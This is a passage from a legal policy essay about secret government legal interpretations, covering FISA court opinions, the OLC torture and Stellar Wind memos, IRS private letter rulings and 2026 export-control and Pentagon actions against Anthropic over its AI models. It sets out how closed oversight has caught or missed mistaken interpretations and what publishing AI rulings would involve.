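The courts never decided who was right about the opinions, because in 2020 the surveillance appeal court held that Congress had not given the FISA court power to hear such claims from the public. The FISA court therefore dismissed the request for the 23 opinions. The ACLU then went to the Supreme Court with the Knight Institute, the Yale clinic and a former Solicitor General, Theodore Olson.

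The Supreme Court declined to take the case on 1 November 2021. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. Gorsuch objected to the government's position that even the Supreme Court lacked power to review the decision, which would leave no court able to decide whether the right existed. "If these matters are not worthy of our time, what is?" he asked. Both justices wanted to hear the case, but neither said that the ACLU should win it.

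A refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, so the constitutional question remains open. For now, people who want a FISA court opinion have to rely on section 402 and FOIA, and under both, officials make the first decision about what to withhold.

### Dividing an AI ruling into rule and facts

Most of the legal questions about AI that officials have so far decided privately look easy to separate from secrets. Commerce could have explained why it treats the use of a model as a "release" without describing any jailbreak. Officials could publish the framework's definition of a state-of-the-art model, and when a developer must submit one, without identifying any company.

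A ruling on a particular model would need more redaction. Suppose officials decide that a model is covered if it can break into a defended test network without human help in at least a certain share of attempts, with or without software tools. They then find that one company's model meets this definition. They could publish the definition, the general nature of the test and their reasons for counting attempts with tools. They could black out the company's name, the model's score, the design of the network and the method of attack. This would be much like the published opinion of February 2013, which left out the person under investigation but kept the legal reasoning.

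Officials can delete a surveillance target's name without changing the rule, but the share of successful attempts is harder to deal with because it is part of the rule. It also shows what level of hacking ability worries the government. If officials delete it, a developer whose model succeeds fairly often cannot tell whether the model is covered, but publishing it with a detailed account of the test may reveal what officials can measure.

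Officials could reduce this problem by using a second, public threshold to decide which models need a review. It could be based on something less sensitive, such as the computing power used in training, as in California's SB 53. Developers would then know when to submit a model, though not whether it would pass. But computing power is only a rough guide to hacking ability, so officials would have to review some harmless models and might miss some dangerous ones. Officials could also publish old capability thresholds once newer models had made them obsolete. This would help outsiders judge past decisions, but not help anyone planning a release.

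The provider case suggests a check for the other redactions, which is to ask whether a different company would need the missing words to know if the rule applied to it. In the imaginary ruling, other companies would need the words about software tools. If officials removed those words to protect the first company, the published text would still read smoothly, but other developers might test their models without tools and wrongly conclude that they were not covered.

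There are so few leading companies that competitors might guess whose model a ruling concerned even with the name removed. In some cases officials would have to choose between protecting the company and telling its competitors what the law is. The waiver in section 402 offers a compromise for such cases. It lets officials withhold the ruling but requires them to publish a summary of the new interpretation.

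Writing rulings with publication in mind would also help. Secrecy News suggested a "tearline" format to the intelligence official, in which the court would put its general findings in one part and the more secret details in another. The official thought it might work, but that it would be "awkward" for agencies to tell judges how to write. An agency that writes its own AI rulings does not have this difficulty. Goitein argues that people who write legal opinions would make them easier to release if they knew disclosure was mandatory, and cites the FISA court's later opinions as evidence.

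Section 402 applies only to surveillance rulings, so AI agencies have no similar duty to review their interpretations for release. FOIA requires them to release any part of a record that they can reasonably separate from the exempt parts, but a requester usually has to sue to challenge their decision about what can be separated. The judge in Protect Democracy's case could read the seven-page framework in private and question each redaction, as the FISA court did in 2014. The judge might still agree with the government, as Pauley did after reading the Section 215 report, but could at least compare the government's claim with the text.

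## Whether closed oversight corrects mistaken interpretations

A judge who reads a secret document in a FOIA lawsuit decides only whether the government must release it, not whether its legal reasoning is right. Defenders of secrecy say other people in government check the reasoning. Government lawyers review each other's work, inspectors general audit their agencies, the FISA court rules on surveillance, and congressional committees can read material that voters cannot. Several secret interpretations later became public, and their histories show whether any of these reviewers caught the problems and how long it took.

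### The interrogation memos

In August 2002 OLC advised the White House on the federal statute that makes torture a crime. John Yoo drafted most of the opinion, and Jay Bybee, then head of the office, signed it. The statute covers acts meant to cause "severe" pain. Yoo and Bybee concluded that physical pain counted as severe only if it was as intense as the pain of a serious injury, such as organ failure, or even death. They took this standard from statutes on emergency health care, which mention severe pain as a sign that a patient may need urgent treatment but do not define it. They also argued that Congress could not apply the torture statute to interrogations the president had ordered as commander in chief.

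On the same day, Bybee signed a second opinion that let the CIA use ten techniques, including waterboarding, on one prisoner. Yoo's 2003 memorandum for the Pentagon, which Feingold later criticised, used much of the same reasoning. According to Goitein, the office saw no legal barrier to slamming prisoners against walls, exposing them to extreme temperatures or depriving them of sleep if the president ordered it.

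Congress was poorly placed to object. The Senate intelligence committee reported in 2014 that the CIA had briefed only its chairman and vice chairman on the interrogations until September 2006.

The correction began inside OLC. Jack Goldsmith, a conservative law professor whom the same administration had appointed, took over the office in October 2003. That December he told the Pentagon to stop relying on Yoo's 2003 memorandum. He also thought the August 2002 opinion on the torture statute was badly flawed, but he had not withdrawn it when the Washington Post revealed its existence on 8 June 2004. He withdrew it later that month and resigned. In his memoir, *The Terror Presidency* (2007), he says he timed his resignation partly to make it harder for the White House to reverse the withdrawal.

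Both sides can fairly cite this episode as evidence. An insider found the error without help from the press, but the worst of the reasoning stayed in force for 22 months, and the leak largely determined when it ended.

OLC kept approving the techniques after it abandoned its original reasoning. Its replacement opinion of December 2004 dropped the comparison with organ failure, but a footnote said that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would not have changed. In May 2005 OLC secretly approved waterboarding again, as well as combinations of techniques. Goldsmith had only partly undone the legal approval, and it ended only after an election, when President Obama told officials in January 2009 to stop relying on these opinions. The Justice Department published them that April.

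The CIA's inspector general, John Helgerson, also completed a secret review of the interrogations in May 2004. He found that interrogators had used waterboarding far more often, and with much more water, than the CIA had led OLC to expect. He could show that they had gone beyond OLC's opinion, but he had no power to overrule it.

### Stellar Wind

In October 2001 President Bush authorised Stellar Wind, an NSA programme to intercept some international communications without the FISA court's approval and to collect phone and internet records in bulk. Congress had made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the only lawful routes to this kind of surveillance inside the United States, so the president needed a legal justification for bypassing them. Yoo provided one in an opinion dated four weeks after the programme started. The government later released 183 words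 of that opinion.

Almost nobody could check Yoo's work. Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that until May 2003 only three people in the Justice Department had access to the programme: Yoo, Attorney General John Ashcroft and the department's lawyer for intelligence policy. Bybee, Yoo's superior for most of that time, was not among them. The NSA's lawyers asked to read the opinion their agency was relying on, and the vice president's counsel, David Addington, refused. The NSA's inspector general did not learn of the programme until August 2002.

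Officials briefed a few congressional leaders on the programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter in July 2003 saying that he could not evaluate it because he was not allowed to consult his staff or a lawyer. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, which was useful as a record of his concern but had no other effect.

The department began to question the opinion after Yoo left in 2003. Patrick Philbin, who took over the work, noticed that Yoo had not accurately described what the NSA was doing, and he pressed for Goldsmith to get access too. By March 2004 the two men had persuaded their superiors that the department could not certify part of the programme as lawful. Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to sign the renewal. The White House counsel signed it instead. Comey, the director of the FBI and several other officials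 then prepared to resign, and the president backed down. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk, and in May Goldsmith wrote a new opinion that based the rest of the programme on Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force.

This is probably the best example that defenders of closed oversight have. Government lawyers found a serious mistake and forced a president to change a secret programme 21 months before the New York Times revealed the programme. But the correction took two and a half years and might not have happened if Yoo had stayed. The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" for the department to rely on one lawyer's assessment, and blamed the lack of review for the assessment's factual mistakes. Commerce's letter to Anthropic raises a similar concern, because no other agency reviewed it.

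The correction was also narrower than it first looked. In July 2004 the FISA court let the NSA resume the bulk collection of internet records under a different statute. The government now had a judge's approval, but the public still did not know that anyone read the statute to allow this.

### Phone records under Section 215

The FISA court took over authorizing the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in May 2006. It accepted that nearly everyone's call records could be "relevant" to terrorism investigations because some of them were, and the NSA could not find those without collecting them all. The judge who signed the first order did not explain this interpretation in writing.

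The government had to ask for a new order roughly every 90 days. By the end of 2013, 15 judges had approved the programme about 35 times, and no phone company had contested an order. Officials often cited the number of judges and approvals as evidence that the programme was lawful. This was weaker evidence than 15 independent decisions would have been, because each judge heard only from the government and could see that colleagues had already said yes.

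Judge Claire Eagan wrote the court's first full opinion on the question in August 2013, more than seven years after the first order and nearly three months after the Snowden leaks. The court had issued a short opinion in 2008, but it addressed whether a different privacy statute barred the orders.

Outside review was much faster. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, concluded by three votes to two that Section 215 did not authorise the programme. The majority pointed out that the NSA collected the records without connecting them to any particular investigation, and that the statute let the FBI, not the NSA, obtain records. It also found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome.

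The Second Circuit reached the same legal conclusion in May 2015. It reasoned that the word "relevant" would limit nothing if it covered any records that might be useful in some future inquiry. Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act the next month, and bulk collection ended in November. The interpretation had lasted about seven years in secret and a little over two more after it became public.

Even after the arguments about Section 215 became public, lawyers disagreed about whether the government's interpretation was mistaken. Two of the board's five members thought it was reasonable, and a trial judge in New York had upheld it in December 2013. In June 2015 a FISA court judge considered the Second Circuit's ruling and disagreed with it. But closed oversight clearly failed to test the interpretation against the arguments later made in public before the government had collected several years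 of records.

### Errors the FISA court did catch

The court did restrict the NSA when it learned that the agency had broken its rules. In January 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been checking new phone records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 numbers, only about 1,900 of which had met the court's standard of suspicion. Judge Reggie Walton found that the limits on searching the records had "never functioned effectively" and made the NSA seek permission for individual searches for about six months. He did not reconsider whether Section 215 allowed the collection at all.

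In October 2011 Judge John Bates found that surveillance under Section 702 was picking up tens of thousands of purely domestic messages a year, and that the NSA's rules for handling them violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. He also complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had revealed a substantial misrepresentation about the scope of a major collection programme. The NSA rewrote its rules within weeks. This secret process corrected a legal error as well as a factual one, without a leak.

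In both cases the court learned of the problem from the government. It has no investigators of its own, so it depends on officials to notice and report their own violations. These reports are some evidence that the system works, but nobody knows how many violations officials missed.

The USA FREEDOM Act tried to address the lack of an opposing side in the FISA court. It requires the court to keep a list of at least five outside advisers and to appoint one when a case presents a novel or significant interpretation of the law, unless the judge finds the appointment inappropriate. The advisers have security clearances and can argue against the government, but they cannot appeal.

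In an early test, closed oversight corrected a mistaken interpretation by the FBI. In January 2018, Congress required agencies to record the search terms they used to look for Americans' information in Section 702 data. The FBI recorded all its searches together, without marking the ones about Americans, and argued that this was enough. Outside advisers disagreed, and so did Judge James Boasberg in October 2018. The appeals court upheld Boasberg's reading in July 2019, and the FBI changed its procedures. The public didn't learn of the dispute until October 2019.

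The two surveillance courts rarely appoint advisers. They did so nine times in 2018, when the FISA court received 1,318 applications, according to the federal courts' annual report. This comparison makes the advisers look less important than they are, because most applications concern one target and raise no new legal question. The share of significant interpretations that an adviser contested would be a better measure, but outsiders cannot calculate it reliably because judges decide which interpretations are significant.

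The advisers do not help at OLC, where much of the secret law in these cases originated and where usually nobody is assigned to argue the other side.

### The opinion on boat strikes

Since September 2025 the US military has attacked boats suspected of carrying drugs in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific. The legal basis is a classified OLC opinion. The federal trial judge Paul Engelmayer (2026) gives the sequence of events in *Opinion & Order*. President Trump directed the Pentagon on 25 July 2025 to use force against foreign criminal groups the government had designated as terrorists. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered strikes on 5 August, reportedly without requiring forces to identify any individual before an attack. The first strike came on 2 September, and OLC issued its opinion three days later.

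In *Declaration of Ryan Watzel*, a sworn statement, one of OLC's senior lawyers says the office had already given some of the advice at a meeting several weeks before it finished the document (Watzel, 2026). Senior lawyers from the White House, the National Security Council and three other agencies attended. If that is right, officials had some legal advice before the first strike, but not the full written argument for it.

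More lawyers worked on the opinion than on Stellar Wind. Charles Young, a former deputy to the Pentagon's top lawyer, told the Senate that it came out of a working group that included the CIA, the State Department and military lawyers. The Washington Post later reported that the group had been unanimous. *Memorandum of Law in Support of Plaintiffs’ Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (Stein, Kaufman and colleagues, 2026), a brief by lawyers for the groups suing to obtain the opinion, includes both accounts.

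Someone outside the group may have dissented. According to Particle.news' *DOJ Overruled SOUTHCOM JAG on Boat Strike Legality as Pentagon Denies Objections*, a summary of other outlets' reporting, the senior lawyer at the military command responsible for the region warned in August 2025 that the strikes could amount to extrajudicial killings, and OLC overruled him. The Pentagon denies that any of its lawyers objected. If the report is true, his warning came before the first strike but did not prevent the strikes.

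Outsiders know the opinion's reasoning mostly from people who have read it. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, said the opinion treats the strikes as part of a "non-international armed conflict", the term in the law of war for fighting between a state and an organised armed group. In such a conflict, a military can kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. Himes explained that, to qualify, the violence must be more than the police could handle and the group must have a military-like hierarchy and aims. The plaintiffs argue that drug cartels do not meet this description and that smuggling is simply a crime.

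The public defence of the strikes may not match the secret one. Trump has said that the drugs on each destroyed boat would have killed 25,000 Americans. Current and former officials told The Intercept (2025) that OLC relied on a different theory, about the sale of the drugs. Critics of the president's argument may therefore be attacking reasoning that the government's lawyers never used.

Members of Congress have had better access to this opinion than their predecessors had to Yoo's, though they had to press for it. *Drug Boat Strikes Spark Debate Over Legal Justification*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that after a classified briefing on 1 October 2025, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the Senate Armed Services Committee wrote to Hegseth requesting any written OLC opinion. CNN revealed on 6 October that one existed.

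| Date | Who had access to the opinion |
|---|---|
| By 7 October 2025 | Young, who told senators that he had read it but had no authority to share it |
| 29 October | A group of senators, at a briefing |
| By 4 November | Himes, who described a document of 48 or 49 pages |
| By 6 November | Senator Tim Kaine and some of his colleagues |
| Mid-November | Members of Congress more widely, and their staffs |
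| By 27 October 2026 | Engelmayer, who had received a copy to review in private |

The first senators on this list read the opinion eight weeks after the first strike. Several readers criticized it. Kaine told the Senate that it contained "critical errors", including a misquotation of documents from when the Constitution was drafted. A historian could quickly check that accusation if the opinion were public. The ACLU's case page, *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*, quotes one senator who thought the opinion "broad enough to authorize just about anything".

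Their criticism did not stop the strikes. By late April 2026 the military had killed at least 185 people in at least 54 strikes, according to Stein and colleagues. The ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026) puts the death toll at 234 by the end of September. Congress looked for other ways to apply pressure. The Washington Examiner's *ACLU sues DOJ for 'immediate' release of legal opinion* reported in December 2025 that a draft of the annual defence bill would have cut Hegseth's travel budget unless he handed over unedited footage of the strikes. A group of former federal ethics officials asked the Justice Department to investigate the opinion.

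This does not prove that closed oversight failed, because many members of Congress support the strikes, and some may have read the opinion and found it convincing. But the critics could not show voters the passages they objected to, so voters could not judge whether the supporters had a good answer.

The opinion may also have weakened another check, the duty of American officers to refuse a patently illegal order, such as an order to murder a civilian. Executive Functions' *The Venezuela Boat Strikes and the Justice Department’s Golden Shield* argues that an OLC opinion approving an operation removes the officer's dilemma over whether to obey, because it protects anyone who follows it from prosecution. Himes similarly said that an officer with doubts can raise them with superiors, but the chain of command soon reaches the people who issued the opinion.

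Some of those officers may never have seen the opinion. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, has used the phrase "rigorously follow" about the guidance. Engelmayer observed, in a passage quoted in ABC News' *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026), that a commander could rigorously follow the guidance without reading the opinion if someone had passed on its main conclusions.

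The opinion also depends on facts that OLC did not gather. Watzel describes an attached statement of facts, which came from the National Security Council's staff or other parts of the executive branch. Whether the cartels are organised enough to be in an armed conflict is partly a factual question. Yoo's legal analysis of Stellar Wind went wrong partly because he had misdescribed the programme, so a reviewer of the boat-strike opinion would need to check the attached facts as carefully as the legal argument.

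The courts have so far considered only whether to release the opinion. On 30 September 2026, Judge Engelmayer ruled that the Pentagon had adopted it as working law by treating it as the effective law and policy on the strikes. This defeated the government's Exemption 5 claims for internal deliberations and legal advice. The privilege for presidential communications might still protect the whole document, unless officials had shared it too widely outside the president's circle of advisers. The judge therefore ordered the government to tell him, privately if it wished, who had had access to the opinion, when and why.

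The government objected that even a closed examination of who had read the opinion would violate the separation of powers. On 27 October Engelmayer called its arguments "baseless". He pointed out that if officials had restricted access as tightly as they claimed, the list of readers would help them win. The dispute is awkward for anyone who defends secret law on the ground that judges can examine it behind closed doors, since the executive was resisting a closed examination.

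The government filed a second declaration from Watzel on 10 November, and the judge issued an order about it a week later. The ACLU lists filings up to 18 November but no release of the opinion. Even if the judge orders publication, that order will not decide whether the strikes are lawful.

Committees that want more than a chance to read a document must also deal with OLC's view of what the president may withhold from them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Applicability of Executive Privilege to Presidential Communications with Private Advisers* (2026), an OLC opinion published in August 2026, concludes that executive privilege can protect a president's confidential conversations with advisers outside government. OLC therefore advises the president on how to refuse Congress, which might want to examine OLC's own work.

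### The errors nobody outside has found

All these cases became public, which makes them a poor sample of secret law. Journalists and leakers look for shocking programmes, so a mistaken reading of a dull statute could remain in use for decades without becoming public. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the OLC documents and FISA court rulings that Goitein found still classified in 2016 contain mistakes.

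Secrecy also hides the successes of closed oversight. Bates's 2011 ruling and Walton's 2009 order stayed secret until 2013, so anyone who judged the FISA court in 2012 would have missed its two sharpest rebukes. OLC's refusals are even harder to see. If the office tells an agency that a plan is illegal and the agency drops it, there is no programme to leak. Closed oversight might work well most of the time and still produce a public record made up mainly of its failures.

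The known cases therefore cannot establish a rate of error or a typical time to correction. They do show that a badly reasoned interpretation can survive for years even when some judges, inspectors or legislators know about it. They also suggest that it helps to have someone review the interpretation who did not write it, or someone argue against the government. Philbin and Goldsmith had no part in writing the opinion they overturned. In the 2018 dispute over FBI searches, somebody had the job of arguing against the government, and in the 2022 service-provider case the company did so itself. There are too few examples to treat this pattern as more than plausible.

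Better evidence would require a sample that leakers and officials had not chosen. Outside lawyers with clearances could read a random selection of secret interpretations from about ten years ago and record which they thought were wrong and whether anyone had since corrected them. The lawyers would disagree about some, as judges did about Section 215, but their results would at least include interpretations that never caused a scandal.

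## How single rulings become precedent and whether courts can review them

The interpretations behind Stellar Wind and the phone-records programme lasted because officials kept applying them. A ruling addressed to one AI company may never matter again, or officials could apply it to other companies until developers treated it as settled and it worked much like an unpublished regulation.

### From one ruling to a body of law

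A single ruling would become precedent in several steps, and it can stop at any of them. Officials first decide one company's case for a reason that would also apply to others. They then reuse that reason in later cases. Companies that hear of these decisions start to plan around them. Eventually, officials feel that they owe the next company either the same answer or an explanation for a different one.

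The table applies these steps to Commerce's position, in its June letter to Anthropic, that letting a foreigner use a model can be an export.

| Step | Evidence that would show it | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Officials rule for one company | The text, with a reason that would fit other companies | Bloomberg published the text, but Commerce has not explained its reasoning |
| The same officials reuse the ruling | A second ruling on the same ground, or an internal file that staff consult | No second letter is publicly known |
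| Other companies rely on it | Contracts, launch plans or legal advice that changed because of it | Signs of worry, but few documented changes |
| Consistency becomes an obligation | Officials follow the ruling when they would rather not, or a company wins a complaint about unequal treatment | None |

Reuse is the hardest step for outsiders to see, because the best evidence would be in the agency's own files. Reliance is easier to see, but outsiders can easily misread it. A week after the letter, Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described growing concern among developers and customers about the government's willingness to intervene. But a company that delays a launch because it fears intervention is not necessarily relying on a particular reading of export law.

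Companies may also adjust to an order that has no legal basis. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic. Several law firms soon suggested that contractors might do best to reconsider their ties to the company, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government later conceded that no statute authorised this ban.

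### Tax rulings before and after 1976

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long told taxpayers who ask how it will tax a planned transaction. Its answer, called a private letter ruling, protects only the taxpayer who asked. Until the 1970s the IRS published very few of these rulings, and they went through all four steps.

The IRS filed the letters it thought useful for reference, and its staff consulted them when similar questions came up. Tax lawyers at large firms collected the letters their clients had received and traded copies, so their clients could find out how the IRS had treated a similar deal, while other taxpayers had to guess. In *Hanover Bank v. Commissioner* (1962), the Supreme Court said that taxpayers could not rely on letters addressed to other people, but it used such letters as evidence of how the IRS understood the statute.

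A dispute about early computers made consistency an obligation for the IRS, at least briefly. In 1955 the IRS told Remington Rand that its machines were exempt from an excise tax. Its competitor IBM heard about the ruling and asked for the same one. The IRS took more than two years to refuse. It then ended Remington Rand's exemption too, but only for future sales, so IBM owed tax for years in which Remington Rand owed none. In 1965 the Court of Claims ordered a refund for IBM. Later courts mostly limited the decision to companies that had requested their own ruling, which a company is unlikely to do if it doesn't know about its competitor's.

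Tax Analysts and Advocates, a non-profit group, sued the IRS under FOIA for letters about tax allowances for mineral producers. In 1974 the D.C. Circuit ordered the IRS to release the letters because they were interpretations the agency had adopted. But it let the IRS withhold technical advice memoranda, which the agency's national office writes for staff auditing a particular taxpayer. Fruehauf, a maker of truck trailers, sued for both kinds of document, and in 1975 the Sixth Circuit ordered the IRS to release both.

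Congress replaced this litigation with a publication system in 1976. Under section 6110 of the tax code, a taxpayer who asks for a ruling also proposes what the IRS should delete from the public version. The IRS removes identifying details, trade secrets and a few other kinds of information. It then notifies the taxpayer of what it intends to publish, and normally publishes the ruling about three months later, though it can wait longer if the transaction is unfinished. A taxpayer who wants more deletions can go to the Tax Court, and anyone who wants fewer can also sue. If somebody outside the IRS, such as a member of Congress, contacted the agency about the ruling, the published version must show the date of the contact and what kind of person made it. A similar note on AI rulings would partly address Conner's worry about political favours.

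Congress also provided that a ruling "may not be used or cited as precedent" unless Treasury regulations allow it. Tax lawyers still rely on the rulings, which commercial publishers reproduce, to predict what the IRS will do. Treasury regulations also let taxpayers cite them to show that they had enough authority for a tax position to avoid a penalty, though a ruling more than ten years old counts for very little. The ban on precedent therefore mainly stops a taxpayer from demanding the treatment somebody else received. The IRS can still treat two similar companies differently, but the second company can now find out and complain.

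The system had gaps because the IRS also gave legal advice in other forms. After the D.C. Circuit ordered the release of memoranda that IRS lawyers had sent to field staff, Congress extended section 6110 to such advice in 1998. The lawyers then claimed that the section did not cover advice they had prepared in less than two hours, much of it sent by e-mail, but the D.C. Circuit rejected that claim in 2007. An AI agency with a similar disclosure duty would also be tempted to issue its rulings in quick messages.

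In 1999, however, Congress made advance pricing agreements confidential after the IRS conceded in a lawsuit that it would have to disclose them. In these agreements, the IRS and a multinational company settle how the company's branches in different countries should price transactions with each other. The IRS only has to publish an annual report on them. AI developers could cite this treatment as a reason to keep their individual agreements secret, because the terms they might negotiate for testing an unreleased model would also contain a lot of business information.

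### Export letters before 2026

Unlike the tax rulings, some of Commerce's earlier is-informed letters were soon followed by public rules. On 26 August 2022, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. AMD received a similar notice, and several makers of chip-manufacturing equipment had already received letters. On 7 October, Commerce issued public rules on advanced chips and chip-making equipment that covered much of the same ground and applied to every exporter. The letters had been a stopgap, which fits Just Security's observation that such letters often come before broader public restrictions.

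By contrast, no matching public rule is known to have followed in 2025 from the notice Nvidia received that April. The notice required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to stay within the published limits, and for any other circuit that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth. It therefore contained a general technical standard. AMD disclosed that it needed a licence for a comparable chip, which suggests that officials were already reusing the standard. In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences, and in August both companies agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from sales of these chips in China.

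In May 2025, Commerce also sent letters restricting sales of chip-design software to China. It withdrew them in early July, during trade talks with Beijing. The restrictions never became a published rule or, as far as outsiders can tell, a lasting secret one.

These examples show that a private order does not have to become secret law, but they are a biased sample. Outsiders know about the letters to Nvidia and AMD because companies listed on a stock exchange must tell investors about events that could seriously affect their business. Nvidia warned that the H20 requirement could cost it up to $5.5 billion. A privately owned AI developer has no such duty. If Commerce wrote to a small developer that quietly complied, officials could keep the letter in their files as a model for the next one.

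### The claims export law leaves open

A company that thinks an agency has misread a statute would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. A court can then set the decision aside if it is contrary to law or if the agency's reasons do not fit the evidence. Congress removed this option for export controls. Section 4821 of title 50, part of the Export Control Reform Act, exempts Commerce's actions under that act from the usual rules on judicial review and rulemaking. An exporter can appeal many decisions within Commerce, but the appeal goes to the head of BIS.

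Courts can still hear constitutional claims, because they will not assume that Congress meant to exclude such claims unless it clearly says so. Daniel Bernstein brought one in the 1990s as a graduate student who wanted to publish encryption software without an export licence. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that the licensing system violated his freedom of speech. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules and said it would not enforce what remained against Bernstein, which gave him much of what he wanted, and a trial judge dismissed the suit in 2003 without setting a precedent.

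A company can also argue that Commerce exceeded its authority, but it has to show more than a mistaken interpretation. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese clothing manufacturer made this argument after Commerce put it on its public list of restricted foreign companies. The company had to show that Commerce had plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific, mandatory prohibition, and the D.C. Circuit thought its claim was unlikely to succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court called this kind of claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

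Some of the best arguments against the letter to Anthropic are much weaker under this standard. Outside lawyers have good reasons to think that a person who uses a model does not receive a "release" of it. But Commerce wrote the definition of a release itself, so a judge who thought Commerce had misapplied it might still find no clear violation of the statute.

A procedural argument may be more promising. The section 4817 process for identifying emerging technologies includes public notice and comment. If the agencies never put models of this kind through that process, a company could argue that Commerce ignored a condition Congress set. Commerce would presumably answer that its military intelligence rule was enough on its own, at least for the countries that rule covers.

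### Who can sue, and who would want to

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a judge can remedy. Anthropic clearly had standing to challenge the June letter, but a competitor that only feared a similar letter probably did not. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could only speculate that the government would intercept their conversations. Secrecy made interception hard to prove, and a company worried about an unpublished AI ruling would face the same problem.

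A favourable ruling, like the one for the imaginary company Larkspur, is even less likely to reach a judge. A competitor that had paid for a review might have standing to challenge the ruling, but only if it learned of it.

The company with the best standing to challenge an order may be the least willing to sue, because it needs the agency's goodwill for its next licence. It also cannot safely ignore the order while it waits for a judge, since a wilful violation of export controls can carry up to 20 years in prison. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* notes that Anthropic took Fable 5 down under threat of penalties. Anthropic did not join the customer's lawsuit over the letter. When asked about the case, it pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for working to resolve the matter quickly, according to Traders Union's *Legion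 LegalTech challenges U.S. order that cut Anthropic model access*.

Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in two courts, so it was willing to sue the government. It probably treated the Commerce order differently because Commerce seemed willing to lift it soon, whereas talks with the Pentagon had failed and the Pentagon's designation threatened billions of dollars in revenue. If companies usually make that calculation, judges will see only the orders that agencies refuse to withdraw through negotiation, and the legal interpretations behind the others will go untested.

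### Legion's lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company, sued on 23 June in the federal trial court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction against enforcement in the meantime, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion claimed a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it described as integral to its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

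Legion's standing was open to attack. Commerce had addressed the letter to Anthropic and restricted only foreign nationals, so the government could blame Anthropic for cutting off an American customer. Legion had a reasonable answer, because a total shutdown was predictable when Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. Legion's claim of harm seems a little exaggerated, since Gizmodo calculated that Fable 5 had been available for only about three days.

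Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. As Harvard Law Review notes, it also relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which bans controls on informational materials. That ban would give Legion the kind of specific prohibition it needed, but Commerce had not used that act for the order, and the Export Control Reform Act has no equivalent ban.

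The judge had little time to consider any of this, because Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, a week after Legion sued (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Legion then had its model back, and there was no order left for the court to block. No ruling on Legion's claims appears to have been published, so the case has not settled whether using a model can be an export.

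Withdrawing an order does not automatically end a lawsuit over it. Otherwise, an agency could drop an order whenever it was about to lose and then issue it again, so the government has to show that it is not reasonably likely to repeat the conduct. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had taken an American citizen off the No Fly List and promised not to put him back on the basis of the information it then had. The Supreme Court let his case continue because the government had not ruled out relisting him if he did the same things again. Legion could make a similar argument, because Commerce has not publicly given up its interpretation. Legion would have more difficulty showing that it would be hurt again, since any new order might concern a model it does not use.

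### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

Judges reviewed the Pentagon's action against Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court.

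On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had illegally retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The first statute concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or secretly alter a military system, and Lin held that an open disagreement over contract terms did not qualify. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum that an official wrote after the February announcements.

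The memorandum shows what can go wrong when officials do not let a company respond. Its main concern was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change how it behaved during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained that it has no access to the models once the Pentagon has installed them, but it learned of the allegation only through the lawsuit. The official who wrote the memorandum repeated the allegation in a sworn statement on 17 March but left it out of another a week later, and the government eventually stopped defending it. Lin held that, unless there is real urgency, officials must tell a company about such a designation beforehand, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer in writing.

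Events after the designation also weakened the government's case. The day after it became final, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026) reports that Lin also cited the government's talks about using Mythos, one of the models Commerce had restricted in June. The government argued that no injunction was needed because it had stopped carrying out the measures. Lin rejected this because the government had stopped only because of her earlier order and still defended the measures.

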